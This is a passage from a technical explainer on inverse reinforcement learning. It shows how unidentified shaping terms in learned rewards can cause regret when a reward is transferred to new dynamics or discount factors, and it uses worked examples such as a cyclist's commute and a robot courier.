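# Transferring learned rewards to environments with new dynamics

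## Rewards, dynamics and what demonstrations reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It takes a set of demonstrations, such as recordings of a person driving, and produces a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions by how desirable they are. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from a reward function and searching for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Used in sequence, the two methods let a machine learn a task whose goal nobody has managed to write down as a formula. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early, well-known case in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

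Learned rewards are appealing partly because they may be reusable. Experts often demonstrate in one place while the machine has to work in another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track and a controller that must then drive on city streets. The streets call for different actions, but the aim of driving is presumably the same, so a reward learned on the track (the source environment) might still produce good driving in the city (the target environment). Reward transfer means optimising a learned reward in the target environment. Whether it works depends on parts of the reward that the demonstrations do not determine.

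### A commute as a decision problem

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a woman cycling to work might face a problem with three states, which are home, a road junction halfway, and the office, where she stays once she arrives. At home she has two actions, taking the towpath along the river or taking the road. The towpath leads straight to the office in ten minutes, but one morning in ten it floods and she ends up back at home. The road takes ten minutes to the junction and ten more to the office, and it never floods.

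The transition law, or dynamics, expresses these facts as probabilities T(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. Here T(office|home, towpath) = 0.9, T(home|home, towpath) = 0.1 and T(junction|home, road) = 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward is −1 for every ten-minute step that begins away from the office and 0 at the office. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

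A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state s onwards. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the first action is a and π chooses the rest. The advantage of a is Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s).

For the cyclist, taking the road has a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.90. Taking the towpath, and trying again after a flood, has a value V that satisfies V = −1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × V, so V ≈ −1.10. The towpath is therefore optimal, and the road has an advantage of −0.80.

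The reward in this example depends only on the state, but a reward may also depend on the action or on the whole transition (s, a, s'). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that averaging a transition reward over the next state turns it into a state-action reward without changing any policy's value. The two rewards are equivalent only under the transition dynamics used to compute the average.

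### Three models of the demonstrator

Suppose an observer watches the cyclist leave home each morning. He knows T and γ and wants to infer her reward. To do so, he needs an assumption about how her behaviour arises from her reward. Skalse and Abate consider three such assumptions standard.

The simplest assumption is that she is exactly optimal, meaning she only takes actions with the highest Q-value. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem this way in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The assumption is brittle because a single suboptimal action contradicts it, and she would take at least one in a morning on the road.

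A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but the more reward a mistake would lose, the less often she makes it. She picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the Q-function of the optimal policy and β sets how strongly she favors actions with higher Q* values. With β = 1, the cyclist takes the towpath on about 69% of mornings.

The third model is the soft-optimal, or maximum causal entropy, demonstrator. She maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number α, for the entropy of her policy, a measure of how random it is. Her action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), and with α = 1 this becomes the form that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use:

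π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a)

The Q in this formula is a "soft" Q-function, which, unlike the Q in the Boltzmann model, counts future entropy along with future reward. A Boltzmann-rational cyclist rates each action as if she will act perfectly from the next step on, while a soft-optimal one allows for her own later randomness. On a commute with one real choice, this raises the towpath's share only from 69% to 70%. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this formulation the most popular in IRL at the time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard setting for research on which rewards demonstrations can identify.

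None of the three models fits human behavior closely. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions, and they note that no model of human choice is likely ever to be error-free.

Noise in the cyclist's choices lets an observer infer how much better the towpath is than the road. If she were exactly optimal, her choices would show only that the towpath is at least as good. If she is soft-optimal, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their Q-values, which here is log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.84. More observations still can't determine the Q-values themselves, because she would take the towpath on 70% of mornings even if 5 were added to both.

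### What the choices leave open

The feasible reward set contains every reward that is consistent with the demonstrations under the assumed model of behaviour. Ng and Russell characterised it for an exactly optimal demonstrator. When the reward depends only on the state, the condition is short, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it in a few lines. In every state, the demonstrated action must lead to next states with at least as high an expected value as any alternative action a:

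Σ T(s'|s,π(s)) V^π(s') ≥ Σ T(s'|s,a) V^π(s'), summing over s'

A constant reward c passes this test because it gives every state the same value, c/(1 − γ), so the two sides are equal whatever the policy. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore consistent with the cyclist taking the towpath, and would be equally consistent with the cyclist taking the road. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics that pick the reward under which the demonstrated policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. These heuristics rule out the constant reward, but their criterion has no connection to how the chosen reward will work in another environment.

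The soft-optimal model also disposes of it in most cases. If every state offers the same number of actions, a soft-optimal demonstrator with a constant reward chooses uniformly at random, so any clear preference rules the constant reward out. A subtler ambiguity survives. Choose any function Φ of states, called a potential, and replace the reward r(s,a,s') by

r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This change is potential shaping. Along any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms, discounted, come to

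[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting term remains, and the policy cannot affect the starting state. Every Q-value in state s shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action does not change. The soft-optimal probabilities do not change either, because the common factor exp(−Φ(s)) cancels when they are normalized. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) requires Φ to be bounded so that the discounted last term vanishes; in tasks that end, it is enough to set Φ to zero at the terminal states.

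If the junction has a potential of 5 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the cyclist receives a bonus of 4.5 for reaching the junction and a penalty of 5 for leaving it one step later. After discounting, the penalty is also 4.5, so the two cancel and her choices don't change. Someone reading this reward would wrongly conclude that she values reaching the junction for its own sake.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only kind of change guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the MDP. An observer who studies only one environment faces more ambiguity. Under a fixed transition law, for instance, moving reward between an action's possible next states does not change behaviour if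 the average reward stays the same. Villin and colleagues note that changing the reward at states no policy can reach also has no effect. The part of the reward that can vary without altering the demonstrated behaviour is its unidentified component.

### Copying, retraining and transfer regret

In winter the river rises and the towpath gets the cyclist to work on only one morning in five, so T(office|home, towpath) falls from 0.9 to 0.2. She still wants what she wanted in summer. An observer who watched her all summer must now direct a robot courier over the same ground, and he could use his records in one of two ways.

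He could copy her policy. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, which fits a map from states to actions and ignores why she took them. The robot would keep choosing the towpath, which is now worth −1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ −3.57 under the true reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in a car that has copied an expert's turns across a city and then reaches an intersection the expert never visited.

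Or he could retrain on a learned reward, running IRL on the summer records and then solving the winter problem from scratch with the resulting reward. As Hao and colleagues stress, this second stage is not meant to imitate the source policy. The outcome depends on which member of the feasible set the algorithm returned. If it returned the true reward, or the true reward plus a constant, the robot takes the road, for a value of −1.90. Suppose instead that it returned a reward of 1 for setting out on the towpath and 0 for everything else. That reward also makes the towpath optimal in summer, so it belongs to the feasible set of an exactly optimal cyclist. In winter it sends the robot to the river again, so retraining gains nothing over copying. The floods even raise the robot's score under this reward, because each return home lets it set out again. Shaping terms can do less obvious damage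 after a change of dynamics.

Retraining on the true reward gives the best possible result in the target environment, but IRL assumes that nobody has the true reward. Researchers can retrain this way in simulations where they wrote the reward themselves, and they use the result as a benchmark.

Transfer regret measures how far retraining on the learned reward falls short of that benchmark. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one and T' for the target dynamics, and let π̂ be the policy that is optimal for r̂ under T'. Then

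regret(r̂, T') = V*(r, T') − V^π̂(r, T')

where V* is the value of the best policy. The true reward does all the scoring, and the learned reward enters only through the policy it selects. From home, the towpath reward has a regret of −1.90 − (−3.57) = 1.67, and the true reward has a regret of zero. The all-zero reward could land anywhere between, since every policy ties under it and the outcome depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Villin and colleagues avoid that problem by including entropy in the values, which makes the optimal policy unique, and they judge a reward by its largest regret over a whole set of dynamics.

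Arora and Doshi recommend the same kind of measure for IRL in general, because two rewards can agree almost everywhere and still produce very different behaviour. The distance between two rewards is therefore a poor guide to behaviour. However, computing the regret requires knowing the true reward.

### The claim that rewards transfer

Ng and Russell called the reward function, in contrast to the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* repeats to motivate IRL. Arora and Doshi, who credit the point to Russell, write that even a slight change in dynamics, such as a different noise level in the transition function, probably makes a learned policy unusable but does not affect the transferability of the reward. If the new environment has extra states, the reward probably just needs extending to them, whereas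 the policy may have to be discarded.

The cyclist's winter is a change of this kind, and the claim holds almost by definition for her true reward. As long as her preferences don't depend on the weather, then under any transition law, the policy that is best for her true reward is the best policy for her. But an IRL algorithm returns one member of the feasible set, which may not be the true reward, and the argument doesn't cover the other members. Arora and Doshi describe this ambiguity, including the all-zero reward, in their chapter on the field's main challenges, but they don't connect it to the earlier claim about transfer.

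Later authors have been more cautious. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) write that because many rewards fit one optimal policy, it is unclear whether a learned reward will transfer to new transition laws at all. Villin and colleagues write only that a reward can transfer "in principle". Skalse and Abate conclude that under all three standard models, the ambiguity is not a problem if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but that nobody can guarantee robust transfer to a new one.

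## How a harmless shaping term becomes harmful when the dynamics change

Shaping does not change the demonstrator's choices, so, as Villin and colleagues note, no number of trajectories from one environment can narrow the estimate of the potential Φ. The reward that an IRL algorithm returns will therefore usually contain some arbitrary Φ. Whether this is harmful in a new environment depends on whether the algorithm attaches the shaping term to transitions or to actions.

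### The remainder

Many IRL methods learn a reward r̂(s,a) that depends only on the state and the action. The shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) contains the next state, so it can enter such a reward only as an average over next states, and the source dynamics T supply the weights:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s), summing over s'

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) states that every state-action reward that induces the same policy for a soft-optimal demonstrator has this form, so the formula covers all the ambiguity in the reward.

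Now suppose a robot plans with r̂ under new dynamics T'. Shaping that is valid there would average Φ with T' instead of T. Adding and subtracting that average gives

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + [γ Σ T'(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a)] Φ(s')

The term in the first square brackets is ordinary shaping under T' and has no effect on behaviour. The last sum is a remainder, e(s,a), so the robot in effect optimises r + e. An action earns a bonus when its old outcomes had a higher potential than its new ones, because r̂ still rewards the action for outcomes it no longer produces.

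The remainder is guaranteed to be harmless, whatever r is, only if it is also a shaping term under T'. That requires another function Ψ with e(s,a) = γ Σ T'(s'|s,a) Ψ(s') − Ψ(s) for every state and action. Any other remainder changes the action probabilities of a soft-optimal policy. A robot that always takes the best action may still behave the same, since for a particular r the remainder may be too small to change which action is best. A remainder that is equal across the actions in each state doesn't affect the choice within that state, but it makes some states more attractive than others, which can change choices in earlier states.

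The size of the remainder limits the damage. Let δ be the largest absolute value of e(s,a). Over a whole discounted future, e changes the value of any policy by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). At worst it raises the value of the robot's policy by that amount and lowers the value of the truly best policy by the same amount. The robot's policy is the best one for r + e, so its true value falls short by no more than the two combined:

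regret(r̂, T') ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)

The factor of 2 is necessary, as an example with two states, X and Y, shows. Suppose that under the original dynamics, action a leads to X and action b leads to Y from either state, and that the target dynamics swap these destinations. If Φ(X) = c > 0 and Φ(Y) = 0, the remainder is γc for a and −γc for b in both states, so δ = γc. If the true reward for b exceeds that for a by slightly less than 2γc, the robot takes a at every step and loses almost 2δ in true reward each time.

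δ itself is at most γ times the largest amount of probability that the change moves between next states, times the gap between the highest and lowest potential. A small change in dynamics therefore does little harm if Φ is moderate, but the demonstrations do not limit Φ. Guarantees for small changes need further conditions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sufficient one for rewards learned from a single expert.

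### Two outcomes swapped

A small example shows the whole mechanism. From a starting state S, action a leads to G, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Action b leads to D, where it receives 0 forever. The reward at S is 0, and γ = 0.9. Then

V(G) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, V(D) = 0, V(S) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The advantage of a at S is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and the advantage of b is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9. G and D each have only one action, so the advantage there is 0. If an IRL algorithm returns these advantages as its reward, that reward is in the feasible set, because the advantage is the true reward shaped with V as the potential and averaged over next states under T. In the source environment, an agent that maximizes this reward correctly chooses a at S.

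In the target environment, the two actions have swapped outcomes, so the same shaped reward gives opposite results depending on how the algorithm stored it.

| Action at S | Leads to, in the source | Leads to, in the target | Reward stored by action | Reward stored by transition, r + γV(s') − V(s) | True value in the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | G | D | 0 | 0 + 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 |
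| b | D | G | −9 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 |

If the reward is stored by action, the robot picks a and earns 0 when it could have earned 9, so its regret is 9. Storing the reward by transition leads the robot to pick b instead, and its regret is 0.

The remainder formula accounts for the difference. It gives 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9 for a and −9 for b, which shifts the comparison by 18 in favour of a, more than the true gap of 9 in favour of b. The regret bound, 2 × 9/0.1 = 180, is very loose here because the remainder appears only at S, and the agent leaves S after one step.

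Shaping in transition form is harmless under any dynamics as long as the discount factor stays the same. The proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) doesn't use the transition probabilities, because the shaping terms cancel along each trajectory. Skalse and Abate show conversely that if two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state the same way, they can differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor. So the harm comes from averaging the shaping term over next states, which replaces the state the agent actually reaches with a forecast made under the old dynamics.

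The literature sometimes blurs the distinction between shaped rewards that depend on the next state and those that depend only on the current state and action. Fu and colleagues state the failure for shaped rewards written r̂(s,a,s'), but their example is a state-action reward in a deterministic environment, and pure shaping in transition form does not fail in this way. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) traces the failure more precisely to a state-action reward built from the old transition function, which may not match the new transitions.

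The −9 in the table's transition column comes from applying the formula with a known V(D), which a learner may not have. The agent never went from S to D by action a in the source environment, so no demonstration covers that transition. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that rewards learned from data can be unreliable on transitions that the source dynamics rule out. A neural network trained only on the two original transitions could return almost anything for the two new ones. Storing rewards by transition therefore protects the robot only if the learned shaping term extends correctly to transitions outside its training data.

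### The advantage as an entangled reward

The example used the optimal value function itself as the potential. This is an extreme case, because the resulting reward, the advantage, encodes everything the old dynamics implied about the best action. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward, since the reward for each action depends on what the optimal policy would do in the training environment.

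*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the highest available reward in every state is 0, then the actions with reward 0 are exactly the optimal ones. No policy can collect more than 0, and a policy that always takes a zero-reward action collects exactly 0. The optimal value is 0 in every state, so each action's Q-value is its immediate reward. The advantage, used as a reward, always meets the condition because the best action in each state has an advantage of 0.

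Knox and colleagues use the theorem to show that the advantage is a safe reward within one environment. Their argument doesn't depend on the transition law or the discount factor, so it also holds in a different environment. A robot that maximises the old advantage there will always take the action that was best under the old dynamics, even if the new dynamics make that action harmful.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 1, the corresponding reward is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it equals the true reward shaped with the demonstrator's soft value function as the potential, and that its own soft value is 0 in every state. The check takes one line. If all future values are 0, the soft value of the present state is

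log Σ exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, summing over a

T does not appear here either. A robot that retrains on log π with the same entropy weight recovers π exactly in any environment with the same states and actions. IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore gives the robot the same policy as behaviour cloning would.

Fu and colleagues saw something similar in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. Their method recovered a shaped advantage when they let the learned reward depend on actions. After they changed the transition matrix, the policy trained on that reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random. Copying the old policy should do roughly that well when the new transitions are unrelated to the old ones. The test is harsh because most practical changes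 leave much of the old policy usable.

Some reward-learning methods produce rewards of this kind in practice. An adversarial IRL method with an unrestricted state-action reward converges to the advantage. Knox and colleagues argue that learning from human preferences can also produce it. Most preference-learning algorithms assume that people compare two clips of behaviour by the reward collected in each. If people instead compare them by how far each departs from optimal behaviour, the algorithm learns an approximation of the advantage and treats it as a reward.

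Such a reward can speed up learning within one environment. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended the optimal value function as a potential for this purpose because it puts everything the agent needs into the immediate reward. That information depends on the source environment's dynamics, so the reward does too.

Learned advantages also contain errors, so the copying is rarely perfect. Knox and colleagues find that these errors affect behaviour only if the highest learned advantage in some state differs from 0. The damage then depends on loops, which are stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. If the learned advantages around a loop add up to more than 0, an agent can repeat it indefinitely to collect more reward. New dynamics may create loops that did not exist in the source environment, and the robot might then do worse than if it had copied the demonstrator.

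### A different discount factor

Transition form offers no protection when the discount factor changes. Suppose the demonstrator discounts by γ and the robot by γ'. Shaping that is valid for the robot would be γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s), so the learned term contains a leftover:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ')Φ(s')

Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps, and the amounts cancel only at the discount factor γ used to compute them. A less patient robot (γ' < γ) receives a bonus for entering high-potential states, and a more patient one (γ' > γ) receives a penalty.

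In the cyclist example from the previous section, a potential of 5 at the road junction gave her a bonus of 4.5 for arriving there and a penalty of 5 for leaving one step later. When a robot courier with γ' = 0.8 sets out, it values that penalty at 4 rather than her 4.5, so the shaping term adds 0.5 to the road's value. Without shaping, the towpath in summer is worth about −1.09 at this discount factor and the road −1.80, so the robot still chooses correctly. A potential of 10 adds 1.0, and the robot takes the road, with a regret of about 0.71. Demonstrations at γ = 0.9 cannot distinguish between the two potentials. Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state example to make the general point that, for any difference between the discount factors, a large enough potential of the right sign reverses the choice.

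If the dynamics change too, and the reward is in state-action form, the two effects combine into one remainder:

Σ [γT(s'|s,a) − γ'T'(s'|s,a)] Φ(s'), summing over s'

The regret bound still applies, with the new discount factor γ' in the denominator. Using the advantage stored by action as the reward again leads to copying, because Knox and colleagues' argument does not involve the discount factor. A robot using this reward keeps the demonstrator's policy even where a more patient agent should act differently.

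### Which changes expose the fault

The remainder is nonzero only if the change in dynamics alters the expected potential of the next state. Suppose the cyclist's learned reward, stored by action, has a potential of 5 at the junction and 0 elsewhere. The winter floods then do no harm, because they shift probability from the office to home, and both have a potential of 0.

The bonus becomes harmful if roadworks turn couriers back half the time on the way to the junction. The learned reward gives 3.5 for setting out on the road (the true −1 plus the average bonus of 4.5), even when the courier doesn't reach the junction. The robot courier therefore keeps trying the road, although under the true reward the road is now worth about −2.64 and the towpath −1.10. If the algorithm had stored the bonus by transition, the robot would have received it only on reaching the junction and would have taken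 the towpath.

The same flood can make the learned reward harmful if the reward contains a different potential. If the learned reward is the cyclist's summer advantage, the robot stays on the flooded towpath in winter and has a regret of 1.67, the same as with direct copying. Whether a change of dynamics is safe therefore depends on which potential the learned reward contains, and the demonstrations do not show that.

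Some changes, such as a new starting state, are safe for every potential because they leave both T and γ unchanged. Another example, from van der Laan and colleagues, is removing options, as when a platform withdraws a product or a hospital restricts the available treatments. Their result also allows the new policy to be more or less random than the old one.

Economists independently reached much the same list. They use dynamic discrete choice models, whose standard version has the same choice rule as the soft-optimal demonstrator, to predict how firms or farmers would respond to a new policy. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) note that with A actions and X states, there are AX payoffs to infer from only (A − 1)X independent choice probabilities. That leaves X free payoffs, one per state, just as a potential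 has one free value per state. They find that the data determine the predicted behaviour when a policy removes an action, with extra conditions if this also removes some states. Earlier work had shown that the data also determine it when payoffs change by a known additive amount, but generally not when the state transitions change. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) found important biases for changes in the discount factor as well.

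Even under fixed dynamics, a shaping term can cause wrong predictions when payoffs change proportionally. For example, a subsidy that cuts a cost by a fixed percentage also scales any shaping in the estimated cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found an effect of this kind in data on US farmland. They compared a model that set certain costs of switching land use to zero with one that estimated them from land resale prices. Both models predicted the same long-run response to crop returns. But they predicted different responses, sometimes in opposite directions, to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, which resembles a fertiliser tax.

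Setting some rewards to zero is a common way to single out one reward function from the feasible set. Hao and colleagues generalize this by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen anchor policy, and the rest of their analysis treats the resulting reward function as the one to transfer. The choice of anchor policy and averages matters as much as any other choice of Φ. In the example with S, G and D, suppose a researcher assumes that the reward is 0 for taking b at S and for the only action available at each of G and D. The reward for taking a at S must then be 9 to keep a as attractive as before. The resulting reward function fits the source perfectly but sends the robot to D after the swap. The assumption was wrong about G, where the true reward is 1, and no demonstration from the source could have revealed the error.

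Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, conclude that the data determine only a narrow set of such predictions exactly, and they compute bounds for the others. The 2021 study, however, finds that most published predictions about changes in the volatility or long-run average of market conditions, which are changes in the transition law, have a unique answer if researchers make parametric assumptions about the payoffs and those assumptions are correct.

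## Rewards that depend on states, on actions or on transitions

A shaping term can do harm only if the learned reward can represent it, so one remedy is to restrict what the reward may depend on. An algorithm can learn a reward that depends on the state, r(s), on the state and action, r(s,a), or on the whole transition, r(s,a,s'). Rewards that depend on more variables can express more kinds of preference, but the demonstrations leave more about them undetermined.

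| Form | What it can express | What a soft-optimal demonstrator in one environment leaves open | Effect under new dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r(s) | How good it is to be in each state | A constant, and also a shaping term if the actions differ too little in where they lead | The constant is harmless; the shaping term can change the best action |
| r(s,a) | Also effort, fuel, tolls and other costs of acting | Shaping averaged over next states under the source dynamics, with one free number per state | The shaping leaves a remainder that can change the best action |
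| r(s,a,s') | Also payments that depend on the outcome | Shaping in transition form, and reward moved between an action's possible outcomes | The shaping is harmless if γ stays the same; the moved reward can change the best action |

### What each form can express

Under a state-only reward, the value of an action is r(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a)V(s'), so two actions can differ in value only through the states they lead to. Such a reward can't represent the effort of the action itself. Suppose the cyclist can ride the last stretch from the junction gently or at a sprint, and reaches the office in ten minutes either way, but the effort of sprinting lowers her reward by 2. If she is soft-optimal, she rides gently about 88% of the time, whereas under any state-only reward she would do so 50% of the time. An engineer could fix this by adding the cyclist's last action to the state, so that arriving out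 of breath and arriving fresh become different states, but this makes the state space larger.

When actions do lead to different places, a state-only reward may fit the behaviour but attribute it to the wrong cause. Suppose the cyclist dislikes the traffic on the road out of her house, which carries a penalty of 1. Only that road leads to the junction, so a learner can lower the junction's reward by 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and reproduce her choices exactly. If the city later opens a quiet lane to the junction, the robot courier will apply the same penalty to the lane.

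Restricting the learned reward to states can lower performance even without transfer. In imitation tests by Fu and colleagues, the restriction cut the score on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, from 1,840 to 892. The drop was much smaller on their other three tasks.

A transition reward adds nothing to a state-action reward in one fixed environment, but the difference matters when the dynamics change. For example, suppose a courier gets a reward of 10 for each parcel that arrives, and parcels sent by the towpath arrive 90% of the time in summer and 20% of the time in winter. The expected reward for using the towpath is then 9 in summer and 2 in winter, but a state-action reward learned in summer would still assign it 9 in winter.

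But the demonstrations don't rule out S'-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Setting out on the towpath has a true reward of −1 whatever the outcome. A learner could instead assign −2 to reaching the office and +8 to being flooded back home, since 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 = −1. In winter these rewards average +6, so the robot sets out on the towpath every morning despite the floods. Shaping therefore doesn't stop a transition reward from transferring, but S'-redistribution can.

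### The case for state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, for a given set of transition laws, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every law in the set. Their Theorem 5.1 shows that a state-only reward learned by IRL is disentangled for all transition laws if the true reward also depends only on the state, the learned reward yields the demonstrator's policy in the source environment, and the source dynamics satisfy a condition they call decomposability.

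Dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can reach both of them in one step with positive probability. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

A grid maze where the robot has to move one square at every step fails the condition. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the robot to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. This leaves the reward ambiguous. We can add c to the reward on black squares and subtract c/γ on white ones, and after discounting the changes cancel along every path. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this construction for periodic environments in general. If the target environment lets the robot stand still, it can stay on a black square and collect c indefinitely. Letting the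 demonstrator wait in the source environment removes the problem, because each square is then linked to its neighbours. Fu and colleagues suggest self-transitions as one way to meet the condition.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 is short. Two rewards that give the same soft-optimal policy differ by averaged shaping, so for some potential f,

r'(s) − r(s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s) for every action a

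Neither reward depends on the action, so the left side doesn't either, and the average of f over next states must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude that all successors of s have the same potential. Decomposability then extends these equalities to all states, so f is constant and r' equals r plus a constant.

### Where the proof needs deterministic transitions

If each action leads to exactly one next state, the average of f is the value of f at that state, and the argument holds. With random transitions it can fail, because equal averages do not imply equal values.

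In an example about learning from two demonstrators, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a transition law with two states, 0 and 1, where every action in either state leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 with probability 0.25. Both states are successors of the same state, so decomposability holds. But because the choice of action doesn't affect the next state, every state-only reward produces the same policy, which picks each action with equal probability. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, yet a reward of −1 in state 1 also fits the demonstrations perfectly.

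With γ = 0.9, the potential that turns the true reward into the wrong one is 4.5 in state 0 and 6.5 in state 1. Although these potentials differ, their average over next states is 0.75 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 6.5 = 5 for every action, as the equation in the proof requires.

Suppose the robot in the target environment can either stay in state 1 or leave for state 0, from which it returns on the next step. Always staying gives a return of 10 under the true reward. A robot with the wrong-signed reward leaves every time and gets a return of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, so its regret is about 4.74.

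The cyclist's commute has the same gap as the extreme case of actions with no effect. From home she can reach the junction, the office or, after a flood, home again, so all three states are linked. Her true reward is −1 at home, −1 at the junction and 0 at the office. A reward of 8.1 at home and 0 at the other two states gives the same choices in summer. This reward favours the towpath because it floods one morning in ten and sends her back home. In winter the robot values the towpath at 8.1/0.28 ≈ 28.9 and the road at 8.1, so it takes the towpath every time and has a regret of 1.67.

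The failure is unsurprising because the reward has more unknowns than the cyclist's behavior can determine. She has only one real choice, so we can observe only one number, her odds between the two routes. A state-only reward for three states has two free numbers, even if we ignore an additive constant.

Fu and colleagues described what their algorithm recovers only for deterministic environments, but their Theorem 5.1 omits this restriction. Gleave and Toyer include it in their version of the algorithm's guarantee and note that many environments are stochastic or fail the linking condition. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a later state-only method, repeats the theorem without the restriction and refers to the original proof.

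### The exact condition

Cao and colleagues work backwards from the demonstrator's policy. They prove that for any policy with positive probabilities, and any function v of states, exactly one state-action reward makes that policy soft-optimal with v as its value function. With an entropy weight of 1 it is

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

The demonstrations fix π but say nothing about v.

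Requiring the reward to be state-only constrains v, because the right side then has to be equal for any two actions a and b in the same state:

log [π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] v(s')

If the reward doesn't depend on the action, any preference between two actions must come entirely from the states they lead to. These preferences give linear equations in v, and the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when v is.

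Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the condition for identifying a state-only reward up to a constant, crediting Cao and colleagues and the earlier econometric work of Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The reward is identified if and only if every non-constant function of the state has, in at least one state, an expected next value that depends on the action. This can be checked with a matrix whose rows are the differences T(·|s,a) − T(·|s,b) for every state s and pair of actions a and b. The condition holds when the matrix's rank, the number of independent rows, is one less than the number of states.

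In the two-state example, all the rows are zero, so the rank is 0 when it should be 1. The cyclist's commute has one row but needs two. If she could also turn back at the junction, an observer who knew how often she did so would have the second row and could recover her reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that decomposability is necessary but not sufficient for identifying a state-only reward. An environment with one action per state can be decomposable even though behavior there gives no information about the reward. When transitions are deterministic, decomposability and the exact condition are equivalent.

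The same equations can also show that it is wrong to assume the reward depends only on states. Sprinting and riding gently both lead to the office, so the right side of the equation for that choice is zero, but the cyclist's log-odds are 2. No v solves that equation, so the data rule out every state-only reward. Environments with few choices, such as her original commute, have no spare equation for this check.

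These results all assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and that her action probabilities are known exactly. If she is exactly optimal instead, her behavior gives only inequalities that the reward must satisfy, and a range of rewards satisfies them even when the exact condition holds.

### A rank condition on the demonstrator's transitions

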